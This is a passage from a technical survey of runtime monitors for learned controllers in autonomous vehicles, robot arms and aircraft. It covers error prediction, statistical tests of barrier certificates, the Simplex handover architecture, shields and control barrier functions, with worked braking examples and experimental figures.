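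Even a monitor that detects novelty well may be the wrong choice. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports experiments in which the best monitor for unfamiliar images was not always the best one for detecting wrong answers. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish three tasks, which they apply to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

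- checking whether the aircraft is within its intended operating conditions, such as weather and position
- detecting images that fit those conditions but differ from the training data
- detecting images on which this particular network is likely to be wrong, whether they are familiar or not

Error detection addresses the danger more directly, but novelty detection is still useful. Hodge and colleagues explain that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, depends on assumptions about operating conditions. A novelty alarm can indicate that those assumptions no longer hold, much as ModelPlex detects that a proof no longer applies. The car may still be driving well, but its earlier tests are no longer good evidence that it will keep doing so.

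### Predicting the error directly

To build an error monitor, developers run the finished network on labelled recordings, mark each frame as a success or a failure, and train a second network to predict these marks. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared this method with novelty detection on LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were off by more than 0.5 m on average. A novelty score computed from LaneSegNet's internal values had an AUROC of 0.729, and an error predictor trained on the same values had an AUROC of 0.773.

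They also tested whether the monitor needs those internal values. A monitor that read only the finished map, including lane lengths, curvature and confidence, reached 0.825. The best monitor that read only internal values reached 0.780, and combining the two brought no clear improvement. They found the same pattern with VAD, a network that plans the car's path. A monitor that read the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that read internal values.

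The VAD result could be partly circular, because the planned path is also used to calculate the error. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other definitions of failure, such as contact with the edge of the road, and the internal values still gave no clear improvement. A company that buys a network without access to its internals may therefore still be able to build a good monitor. But even after the better LaneSegNet monitor rejected the riskiest 40% of frames, 23.5% of the remaining frames were failures.

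Missed objects seem harder to predict than inaccurate lanes. Yatbaz and colleagues tested their activation monitor on 6,019 frames from 150 drives. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed a road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side, which happened in 15% of frames. The monitor's AUROC was 0.704 with four frames and 0.686 with one, compared with 0.617 for a nearest-neighbour score.

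To detect 95% of the frames with a miss, Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor had to raise an alarm in 76% of the frames without one. Only about 18% of its alarms would then be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. To detect half of the frames with a miss, it would still flag 24% of those without one. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

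### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

An error predictor can also compare the monitored network with a more general one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use this approach to predict when the object detector YOLOv8 misses people. Their monitor, KGFP, works as follows:

1. It takes YOLOv8's internal features for small, medium and large objects.
2. It runs the same image through DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images.
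3. It converts the information from each network into a list of 64 numbers.
4. It treats the two lists as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of more than about 32°, it rejects the image as unsafe.

During training, an image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses at least one person in it. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. Zimmermann and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to produce large angles too, because two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular.

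They used 64,115 everyday photographs of people from the COCO dataset, setting aside 10% to choose the threshold, and tested the monitor on 2,693 others. They chose the threshold so the monitor would reject 5% of the safe images, and used the same threshold for six unfamiliar image styles. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Images | No monitor | Nearest-neighbour score | KGFP |
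|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Average of all six unfamiliar styles | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On everyday photographs, KGFP cut the share of people that YOLOv8 missed in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%, which is still about one person in six. Three novelty scores, including the nearest-neighbour score, had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.54 on these photographs, compared with 0.929 for KGFP. This supports the objection to novelty detection, because YOLOv8 missed many people in images that were not unusual.

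The results for unfamiliar styles are much weaker. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for these as well, but its results average 34.2%. In cartoons, YOLOv8 missed four out of five people in the images that KGFP accepted, so unfamiliar images did not reliably produce a large angle. Cartoons have little relevance to driving, but the improvement in bad weather was also only 5.3 percentage points.

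The comparison with novelty scores gives KGFP an advantage, because only KGFP learned from examples of missed people. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a monitor on the same labels using only DINO's features, and it reached 69.1% on everyday photographs. A version that kept both networks but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier reached 83.7%. Combining the two networks therefore accounts for far more of the improvement than the angle does.

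KGFP labels a whole image and does not indicate where the missed person is. An image with one undetected person in a distant crowd gets the same label as one with an undetected person directly in front of the car. A braking system would need to distinguish between these cases.

### Explaining which conditions make perception unreliable

A KGFP alarm does not show why the detector is likely to fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor whose rules people can read. Its inputs are conditions such as weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast. During training, the monitor groups similar conditions and represents each group by a typical example, called a prototype. Each rule has the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, the detector is reliable" (or unreliable).

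The rules are fuzzy, meaning that conditions can belong to a group to varying degrees. The degree of membership is 1/(1 + d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the prototype and σ measures the group's spread. It is 1 at the prototype and falls to 0.5 at a distance of σ.

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from real driving, each labelled with whether another YOLO detector had missed an object in it. The monitor found ten groups of images and classified two as unreliable. One contains very dark images taken on city streets on clear nights, and the other contains images with particular brightness and contrast values, taken on city streets on overcast days. Engineers can disallow operation in such conditions or collect more training data for them.

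The monitor did much worse as an alarm. Salvi and colleagues tested it on images from the conditions that were still permitted. In about 0.5% of these images, the detector missed a stopped car in the vehicle's path, and the monitor caught none of these misses. It intervened needlessly in 3.2% of images, while the other monitors in the test did so in 39% to 77%. But a monitor that never raised an alarm would also have caught none of the misses, and it would have made no needless interventions.

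According to Salvi and colleagues, the monitor did not make the system safer because unreliable conditions had been excluded, which left it little to improve. Hazardous misses were indeed rare in the test, but the detector still missed at least one object in about 40% of the permitted images. The conditions the rules classify as reliable are therefore only relatively reliable, and engineers would need more evidence before using them as operating limits.

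### Comparing a driving model's reasoning with its path

Some newer driving models write a short explanation of each planned path, so a monitor can also check whether the path matches the explanation. For example, if the text describes a lane change to the left, the path should move into the left lane. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that plans the next 6.4 s of driving.

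Comparing the text with the path is difficult because the text refers to lanes while the path is a list of coordinates. In one case the model wrote that the car should move slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin, but the planned path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The two were consistent because the road curved right and the path moved left within the lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. The best monitor therefore uses a map to calculate the path's position within the lane. It passes these figures and the text to another AI model, which rates their agreement from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

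Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path in a simulator built from recordings of real drives, and labelled them by hand. They found the text unreliable in 50 pairs, mostly because it described something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. They tested the monitor on the other 100 pairs, 9 with unsafe paths and 91 with safe ones.

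The monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths with each of the four AI models tested as the judge. It also raised between 18 and 38 false alarms among the 91 safe cases, depending on the judge. With the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, 7 of the 25 alarms were for unsafe paths. Better judges would not remove most of these false alarms, because people also found a mismatch between text and path in 19 of the safe cases. With only nine unsafe paths, the results are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

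The other two unsafe paths matched their text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have accepted them. Yu and colleagues then collected 15 more unsafe paths from hazardous or unusual scenes, and 5 of these also matched their text. The monitor flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, but up to two of the flagged paths matched their text and were flagged only because the judge wrongly rated them inconsistent.

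Two simpler monitors that ignored the text detected fewer unsafe paths. An autoencoder flagged 3 of the original 9 and raised 16 false alarms. A rule that checked for other road users within two seconds' travel flagged 4 and raised 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues note that stronger monitors of this type might do better, but their simulator did not supply some of the information those monitors need, such as the state of traffic lights.

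The main obstacle to using the consistency monitor on the road is that people selected the reliable text by hand. Of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150 pairs, 8 were left out of the test because their text was unreliable. If the model describes a clear gap in the next lane that doesn't exist and plans a path into it, the text and the path agree, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

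## Testing whether a safety certificate still holds

ModelPlex tests whether a safety proof still applies by comparing each measured step with the equations of motion. This works less well when the motion is partly random, because gusts, sensor noise and other road users make single steps differ from any prediction. For systems with random motion, engineers prove, usually with a barrier certificate, that the probability of leaving the safe set is small. A monitor then needs statistics to test whether the certificate still holds.

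### Three conditions and a bound

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number, the barrier value, to every state x. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every state outside the safe set.
- From every state in the safe set, the average barrier value one step later is no higher than the present one.

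If all three hold, a machine that starts in state x₀ leaves the safe set with probability at most B(x₀), however long it runs. To see why, suppose B(x₀) is 0.05 and each run is frozen as soon as it leaves the safe set. The average barrier value over all runs then never rises above 0.05. Every run that has left has a barrier value of at least 1, and no run has a negative value, so if more than 5% of runs had left, the average would be above 0.05.

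One of Cao and colleagues' test systems is simple enough to check by hand. Its state is a single number x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The next state is r·x(1 − x²), where r is a random number between −1 and 2, and the certificate is B(x) = x². The average of r² is 1, so the average of B after one step is x²(1 − x²)², which is never higher than x². From x = 0.4, the probability of ever leaving that range is therefore at most 16%. A valid certificate can greatly overstate the risk, as this one does. The true probability is zero, because x(1 − x²) never exceeds 0.385 in magnitude, which keeps the next state between −0.77 and 0.77.

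### Why a learned certificate can fail

For more complicated machines, developers train a neural network to serve as B. Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states, but *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that this alone does not make the network a certificate. Cao and colleagues found a state where one of their learned certificates had a value of 0.127, but its average value one step later was at least 0.133.

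Verification before deployment can find such errors, but according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), distribution shift voids the guarantees of statistical verification methods. A certificate that was valid in simulation may therefore fail on the physical machine, or after a part wears out.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) shortens verification by checking only the region that the machine could reach next. The paper tests this on a simulated satellite approaching another. For one network, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours, whereas the local check averaged less than 16 ms per 100 ms control step. The check found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 s ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 s ahead. However, it predicts the reachable region from a model, so it cannot detect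 when the real satellite moves differently from that model. To detect this, a monitor has to compare the certificate with observed motion.

### Betting against the certificate

If the motion has no random part, a single forbidden change in the barrier value disproves the certificate. With random motion, a single rise does not disprove it, because the barrier value can rise even when the certificate is valid. In the example with B(x) = x², this happens in about a third of steps when x is near 0.

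Cao and colleagues' monitor therefore accumulates evidence over many steps. It treats each step as a bet that the barrier value will rise:

1. At the start of a run, set the evidence score to 1.
2. Before each step, choose a bet size λ, using only what has happened so far.
3. After the step, calculate the change δ in the barrier value and multiply the score by 1 + λδ.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted probability of an alarm during a run in which the certificate holds.

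Suppose α is 5%, so the threshold is 20. With a bet size of 10, a rise of 0.02 in the barrier value multiplies the score by 1.2, and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.8. If the value rises by 0.02 at every step, the score goes from 18.5 at step 16 to 22.2 at step 17, which triggers the alarm. If one step in four is a fall instead, the alarm takes about 37 steps. If rises and falls are equally common, each pair multiplies the score by 0.96, so the score shrinks.

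The score must never become negative, so a bet size of 10 is allowed only if the barrier value cannot fall by more than 0.1 in one step. If no such limit is known, the monitor limits the bet to 1/B(x), because the barrier value cannot fall below zero.

If the certificate holds, the average change δ is zero or negative, so no multiplication raises the average score, and it never exceeds 1. This remains true if we freeze each run's score when it first reaches 20. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, the average would be above 1, so at most 5% do. This result is called Ville's inequality, and *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses it to bound the probability of leaving a safe set, by the same argument as for B(x₀).

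The 5% covers the whole run, so the monitor can check the score after every step, whereas the conformal guarantee for a single forecast applies only at one chosen moment. But the 5% applies to each run separately, so 1,000 runs could produce about 50 such alarms. To limit the total probability to 5% over 100 runs, engineers could allow 0.05% per run. This raises the threshold to 2,000 and delays the alarm in the example from 17 steps to 42.

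### Choosing the size of the bets

The guarantee holds for any rule that chooses bets from past data, but a poor rule detects little. An obvious rule is to bet 1/B(x) every time. The score then equals the current barrier value divided by the starting value, so the alarm is raised when the barrier value has grown twentyfold. This works well when the starting value is 0.001. But with a starting value of 0.1, the barrier value would have to reach 2 to raise the alarm, and a value of 1 may already mean the machine has left the safe set.

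Cao and colleagues instead set the bet by dividing the sum of recent changes in the barrier value by the sum of their squares. The bet is large when the barrier value has been rising steadily, and zero when it has mostly been falling. Each change's weight falls by 8% per step. Without this discount, the sum would equal the current barrier value minus the starting value, so a long early fall could hide a recent rise.

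### What an alarm means

An alarm indicates that the certificate has lost support, not that a violation is near. The evidence score measures how strongly the observed motion contradicts the certificate, while the barrier value bounds the probability of leaving the safe set from the current state if the certificate holds. A machine that drifts close to the edge of its safe set through bad luck may have a barrier value of 0.9 and no alarm, because a valid certificate allows for some bad luck. A machine in the middle of its safe set can trigger an alarm if its barrier value keeps rising when it should not.

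To gather evidence that a system is safe, a monitor has to test the claim that it is unsafe, because the absence of an alarm is also not evidence that the certificate holds. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, run such a test on the safety margin that a robot keeps because its model is imperfect. In their example, the monitor tests the claim that the model's error exceeds the margin at least 10% of the time. It keeps a score of the evidence against this claim, starting at 1. Each step where the error stays within the margin multiplies the score by 1.05, and each step where the error exceeds it multiplies the score by 0.55. After 62 steps with no error above the margin, the score passes 20 and the monitor rejects the claim. A single error above the margin cancels about 12 steps within it. The rejection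 shows only that the margin was adequate at some point during the test, so Trakas and colleagues add a buffer in case the risk has since grown.

### Alarm rates under valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with α at 5%. For the system with B(x) = x², the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. An oscillator with a valid certificate triggered no alarms.

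A push added from step 100 onwards then made the oscillator's certificate invalid. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states, compared with 18% when the monitor always bet 1/B(x). For another oscillator, with a learned controller and a certificate that was invalid from the start, the figures were 79% and 24%.

With a threshold that was higher early in the run, the monitor raised an alarm in only 47% of runs for each of the two invalid certificates. The pushed oscillator never left its safe set, so all of its alarms were false alarms in the sense of the braking example, even though its certificate was invalid. The other oscillator left its safe set in 42.9% of runs, and stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%.

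In the same month, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) developed a similar betting monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. It covers a wider class of certificates, including ones that prove a machine will reach a target. In one test, they weakened a controller's commands by 5%, which violated the certificate at every step. Each of three versions of the monitor detected this in fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened the commands by 20%, every version detected it in all 50 runs, but median delays ranged from 1,349 to 2,264 observations, which is at least two minutes at ten observations a second.

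Some violations occur only in part of the state space. In a simulated building that lost 8% of its heating, a version that gave more weight to past observations from similar states detected the violation in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. The other two versions detected it in none. Weak violations take especially long to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a detection guarantee in which halving the strength of a violation quadruples the number of observations needed.

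### The robot-arm experiment

Cao and colleagues also tested their monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate, or put a wine bottle on a rack, without leaving a box-shaped workspace. For each task, they trained a barrier network on 20 runs without faults and 120 constructed unsafe states. The network's input was 134 numbers from the simulator, including the exact positions of the objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of these, and errors in the estimates would also change the barrier value.

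The experiment included six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 90°, 137° or 180°, and a fourth combined the 90° rotation with motors that ignored small commands. In the other two, a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons pushed the hand. With ten starting states for each task, this gave 180 faulty runs. An alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

With the stop, the arm left the workspace in 19 of the 180 runs, down from 83 without it. In one run with the wine bottle and reversed commands, the alarm came at step 154, and the arm would have left at step 206 without the stop. That warning time of 52 steps, or 2.6 s, was also the median among the runs in which an alarm preceded the exit.

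The 19 remaining failures included seven with the 25-newton force and five each with the 137° and 180° rotations. In the fastest cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than 2 s after the start. The score had to reach about 4 by then, but it grew too slowly. A monitor that accumulates evidence protects poorly against sudden faults, so a direct check of the arm's distance to the edge of the workspace would be a useful addition.

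The monitor raised an alarm in 137 faulty runs, so at least 54 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace. For example, the 10-newton force never pushed the arm out of the workspace but triggered alarms in 15 of 30 runs. These stops did little harm, because the faults already kept the arm from completing most tasks. It completed 12 of the 180 tasks without the stop and 10 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

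### The price of early alarms

The threshold can change over time instead of staying at 1/α. Cao and colleagues tested one that starts low, so that alarms come early, and one that starts high, so that brief fluctuations at the start do not trigger an alarm. The figures above come from the threshold that starts low. The table compares both with the constant threshold for the robot arm, where α was 10%.

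| Threshold during the run | Limit on the chance of an alarm if the certificate holds | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace despite the stop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 63 | 65 | 12 |

Changing the threshold from a constant 10 to the rising one adds only six alarms but prevents 21 more exits, because many alarms come sooner. However, it weakens the guarantee. Cao and colleagues show that no threshold fixed in advance can fall below 1/α at any step and still keep the limit at α in every case. The weaker guarantee did no visible harm in this test, since none of the three thresholds caused an alarm in the runs without faults. The test also favours early alarms because the arm can safely stand still, unlike a car on a motorway.

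### Repairing the controller and the certificate

Developers can also use runs that end in an alarm to find where the certificate or the controller fails. Cao and colleagues used three additional runs to estimate how the faulty robot arm responded to commands, then adjusted π0.5's commands to compensate, without retraining the model. The arm then left the workspace in 1 of 180 runs, down from 83, and completed 101 tasks, up from 12. Alarms fell from 137 to 33. The correction assumes that the hand's movement is a linear function of the command plus a constant, which suits rotated commands and steady forces well. A fault that changes from moment to moment would be harder to correct.

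Early alarms can leave too little data for a repair. In the bowl task with commands rotated by 137° or 180°, the lowest threshold stopped the data-collection runs after 23 to 38 steps, and the corrected arm then completed 1 of 20 tasks. With a constant threshold, the runs were longer and the corrected arm completed 16.

For the oscillator with the learned controller, Cao and colleagues retrained the controller and the certificate together. The share of runs that left the safe set fell from 42.9% to 0.04%, and the alarms disappeared. For the pushed oscillator, whose motion had never been unsafe, retraining the certificate alone was enough to remove the alarms. The absence of alarms does not prove that either new certificate is valid.

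*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) had already used monitored runs to repair controllers and certificates, but for machines without random disturbances. One version of its monitor tests the certificate on two successive observations and needs no evidence score, but on a machine with random disturbances this test would also flag harmless fluctuations. A second version estimates how soon a violation could occur if the machine accelerated towards it as hard as possible. Both versions collect the states they flag, which developers use to retrain the controller and the certificate.

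Yu and colleagues tested this repair method on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 others. Before the repair, the drone was in a safe state 93.99% of the time. Retraining only on states in which it had become unsafe raised this to 96.61%. Including violations of the certificate, which provided useful training examples from before a collision, raised it to 99.13%. The repaired drone still spent an average of about one second of each two-minute flight in an unsafe state. The certificate's condition on how the barrier value may change held 91% of the time, up from 45%, so the repaired certificate still did not prove safety. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired controller and recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

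Repairing a certificate can restore the safety proof if the equations of motion are known. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a machine that meets a new permanent obstacle. The method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the old controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first recalculates only the last layer of the certificate network. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both. A verifier then checks that the old and new certificates fit together where the machine enters and leaves the box.

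The method succeeded for all five new obstacles on each of four small benchmarks, whereas retraining everything usually failed to finish within two hours. Most repairs took well under two minutes, but the first one for a pendulum took over 15 minutes. These times are practical for a mining robot that will pass the same obstacle every day, but too slow for responding to a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road. The method would not have helped the robot arm with rotated commands, because the fault changed the equations of motion that the repair depends on.

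## Taking control away from the learned controller

The robot arm in the certificate experiments could stop safely by locking its joints, but a car at 20 m/s or an aircraft in flight needs a second controller that can take over while it is moving, and a rule that triggers the handover early enough.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

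Simplex has three components. The learned controller proposes a command in every control cycle. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse fully, for example because it only brakes. The decision module is the runtime monitor, which passes either the learned controller's command or the backup controller's command to the actuators.

The safety proof covers only the backup controller and the decision module, so, as with ModelPlex, it still holds if the learned controller changes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, caution that the design still requires some confidence in the learned controller. If a car's learned controller kept proposing dangerous commands, the car would be safe but would spend most of its time braking.

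### When to hand over

The decision module can intervene only once per cycle, so it has to look one cycle ahead. Let x be the current state, u the proposed command, and f(x, u, w) the state one decision cycle later, where w stands for disturbances such as gusts. The module accepts u only if

f(x, u, w) is recoverable for every disturbance w that the model allows.

The module checks each command from the learned controller and accepts it only if it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over, and by definition it keeps the machine in recoverable states. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore remains in recoverable states.

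In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s is recoverable if the measured gap is at least 33 m. Suppose the module decides every 0.1 s and the learned controller outputs a command to hold the car's speed. The gap will be 2 m smaller at the next decision, so the module has to reject this command at any gap below 35 m. A module that tested only the present gap would accept the command at 34 m. A tenth of a second later the gap would be 32 m, and full braking would stop the car 1 m from the obstacle instead of 2 m.

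The limit depends on the command. If the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² for one cycle, the car reaches 20.3 m/s before the brakes can act, and the limit is 35.8 m. If it proposes full braking, the module can accept the command down to 33 m. The limit also depends on the cycle length. With a decision only every 0.5 s, the module would have to reject a command to hold speed at distances below 43 m.

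The recoverable states depend on the backup controller. One that could also steer round the obstacle would recover from gaps below 33 m, but would be harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set of recoverable states that any controller could achieve. Engineers rarely know even their own backup controller's recoverable states exactly. If they underestimate the set, the module hands over too early, and if they overestimate it, the guarantee no longer holds.

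### Computing a region in advance

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V never increases under the backup controller within the region where V(x) ≤ 1, a machine that starts in that region stays there. If the region also lies inside the safe set, all its states are recoverable.

Suppose a motor has to keep a pole upright, and engineers have shown that the pole is recoverable and will never lean more than 10° if V = (θ/10)² + (ω/50)² is at most 1. Here θ is the pole's angle from the vertical in degrees and ω is its speed in degrees per second. A pole at 6° and 30° per second has V = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so it is recoverable. At 8° and 40° per second, V is 1.28, and the analysis doesn't show whether the pole is recoverable.

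The module needs only a few multiplications per decision. But this region is an ellipse that has to fit inside the true set of recoverable states, which usually has a different shape, so the module often hands control to the backup controller earlier than necessary.

### Computing reachability during operation

In every cycle, the decision module can instead compute where the machine could go if it carried out the proposed command and the backup controller then took over. This is the same reachability analysis that verifiers use before deployment, but it starts from the present state and only has to cover the next few seconds.

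Suppose the measured gap is 38 m with an error of up to 1 m, the speed is 20 m/s, and the brakes slow the car at between 7 and 8 m/s². If the learned controller holds its speed for another 0.1 s and the car then brakes, it will stop between 0.4 and 6 m from the obstacle. Part of this range is below 2 m, so the module rejects the command.

The computation has to finish within the decision cycle. If it doesn't, the module rejects the command, which is safe because the previous cycle's check showed that the present state is recoverable. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that tight enclosures for machines with nonlinear motion usually take too long to compute during operation. Looser enclosures are faster to compute but cause unnecessary handovers.

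The computation can be very fast for linear motion. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) computed bounds on the future positions of seven simulated robots, with 28 state variables in total. This took about 1.5 ms on a laptop when the sensor readings were uncertain and 2 ms when disturbances acted on the robots.

### Checking the backup plan itself

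Mehmood and colleagues also removed the requirement to verify the backup controller. Their black-box Simplex checks a specific plan instead:

1. The learned controller proposes a command for the next cycle.
2. The backup controller plans a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and is meant to end in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence, or encloses all possible outcomes if the model includes disturbances.
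4. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and executes its first command. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the plan it already has.

At a gap of 36 m, the sequence "hold 20 m/s for 0.1 s, then brake fully" would stop the car 3 m from the obstacle, so the module stores it. One cycle later the gap is 34 m, and the same sequence would stop the car only 1 m from the obstacle. The module rejects it and continues with the stored plan. The next step in that plan is full braking, which stops the car 3 m from the obstacle.

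If the module starts with a safe plan, it will always have one, because it replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. The machine therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that the module's model is correct.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup controller used neural networks from ACAS Xu, which were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500 feet. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

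Black-box Simplex also interfered less than the networks alone. With four aircraft, the networks kept the planes 5,342 feet apart, while black-box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart and stay closer to their straight routes.

Such a plan takes time to check. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 s. The controllers made a new decision every 2 s. Without faster or parallel simulation, a real system of this size would keep falling back on stored plans.

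### Giving control back

If the decision module returns control as soon as the backup controller has gained a little margin, the learned controller may use up that margin at once. The car would then alternate between accelerating and full braking several times a second. This switching, called chattering, wears out actuators and can make the machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a robot's deviation from its path grows by 20% after every handover before shrinking. If the module switches ten times, each time at the peak, the deviation grows to about six times its original size.

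A common remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues' module takes control when V reaches 1 and returns it only when V has fallen below 0.1. Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time under the backup controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), the learned controller regains control only if its command leads to a recoverable state and the dwell time has passed.

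Neither remedy ensures that the original fault is gone. If the learned controller still fails to detect the obstacle, it will steer towards it again each time it regains control. After serious interventions, a person can decide instead whether to return control to it.

### Shields for temporal-logic requirements

A monitor can correct single actions instead of replacing the learned controller for several seconds. The adaptive shield for trains took its conditions from a proof about the equations of motion. If a machine has a finite number of states and actions, software can generate a shield directly from a temporal-logic requirement and a model of the surroundings. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys this approach.

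The software treats the problem as a game between the machine and its surroundings. It marks every state that violates the requirement. It then marks every state in which the surroundings can force the machine into a marked state whatever the machine does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. In the remaining states, the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

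Suppose a robot in a corridor must visit its charger at least once every six steps, and can move one cell per step. It is two cells away with three steps left. Moving away would leave it three cells from the charger with two steps left, so the shield blocks this action. Waiting is still allowed. But if the model allows a person to obstruct the corridor for one step, the robot needs that step in reserve, and the shield blocks waiting too. The shield must track the steps left because the robot's position alone does not determine which actions are safe.

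A shield can remove unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses, or replace an unsafe action after the controller chooses it. If the environment behaves randomly, there may be no completely safe action, so a probabilistic shield blocks actions that are too unlikely to meet the requirement.

The main limitation is that the software has to analyse and store the safe actions for every reachable state, and the number of states grows quickly with each additional robot, person or counter. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version that analyses only the next few steps while the machine is running. Its computing time has no guaranteed limit, so it suits machines that can safely wait for an answer.

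### Control barrier functions

For continuous commands such as acceleration, a monitor can look for the safe command closest to the proposed one. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive only in safe states. It is a control barrier function if the actuators can always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive constant. The inequality limits how fast h may fall, and the limit shrinks with h, so h approaches zero without crossing it. For example, if h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 3 m/s when it is 3 m away.

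The monitor, called a safety filter, then solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality and the actuators' limits. A safe command passes through unchanged. This function directly limits the next command, whereas the barrier certificates in the statistical tests bound a probability.

In the braking example without the 0.3 s delay, a suitable function is

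h = gap − 2 − v²/16,

the distance left over after full braking. If the car accelerates at a, where negative values mean braking, h changes at the rate −v − va/8. With α = 1 per second, the inequality becomes

a ≤ 8(h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s and a gap of 47 m, this allows the car to hold its speed. At 37 m it requires braking at 4 m/s², and at 27 m full braking. The filter therefore starts braking early and gently, whereas Simplex would do nothing until just before 27 m and then brake fully. A larger α lets the car come closer before the filter acts.

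The function has to include the speed. If h = gap − 2, its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the acceleration command, so the filter could not satisfy the inequality by changing that command.

Jäger and colleagues (2026) note that finding a suitable function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators is still an open problem. They also warn that several constraints can conflict and leave the filter with no permitted command, and that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can cause chattering. If the command enters the equations of motion in a complicated way, the optimisation time is hard to bound.

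### Choosing between correction and handover

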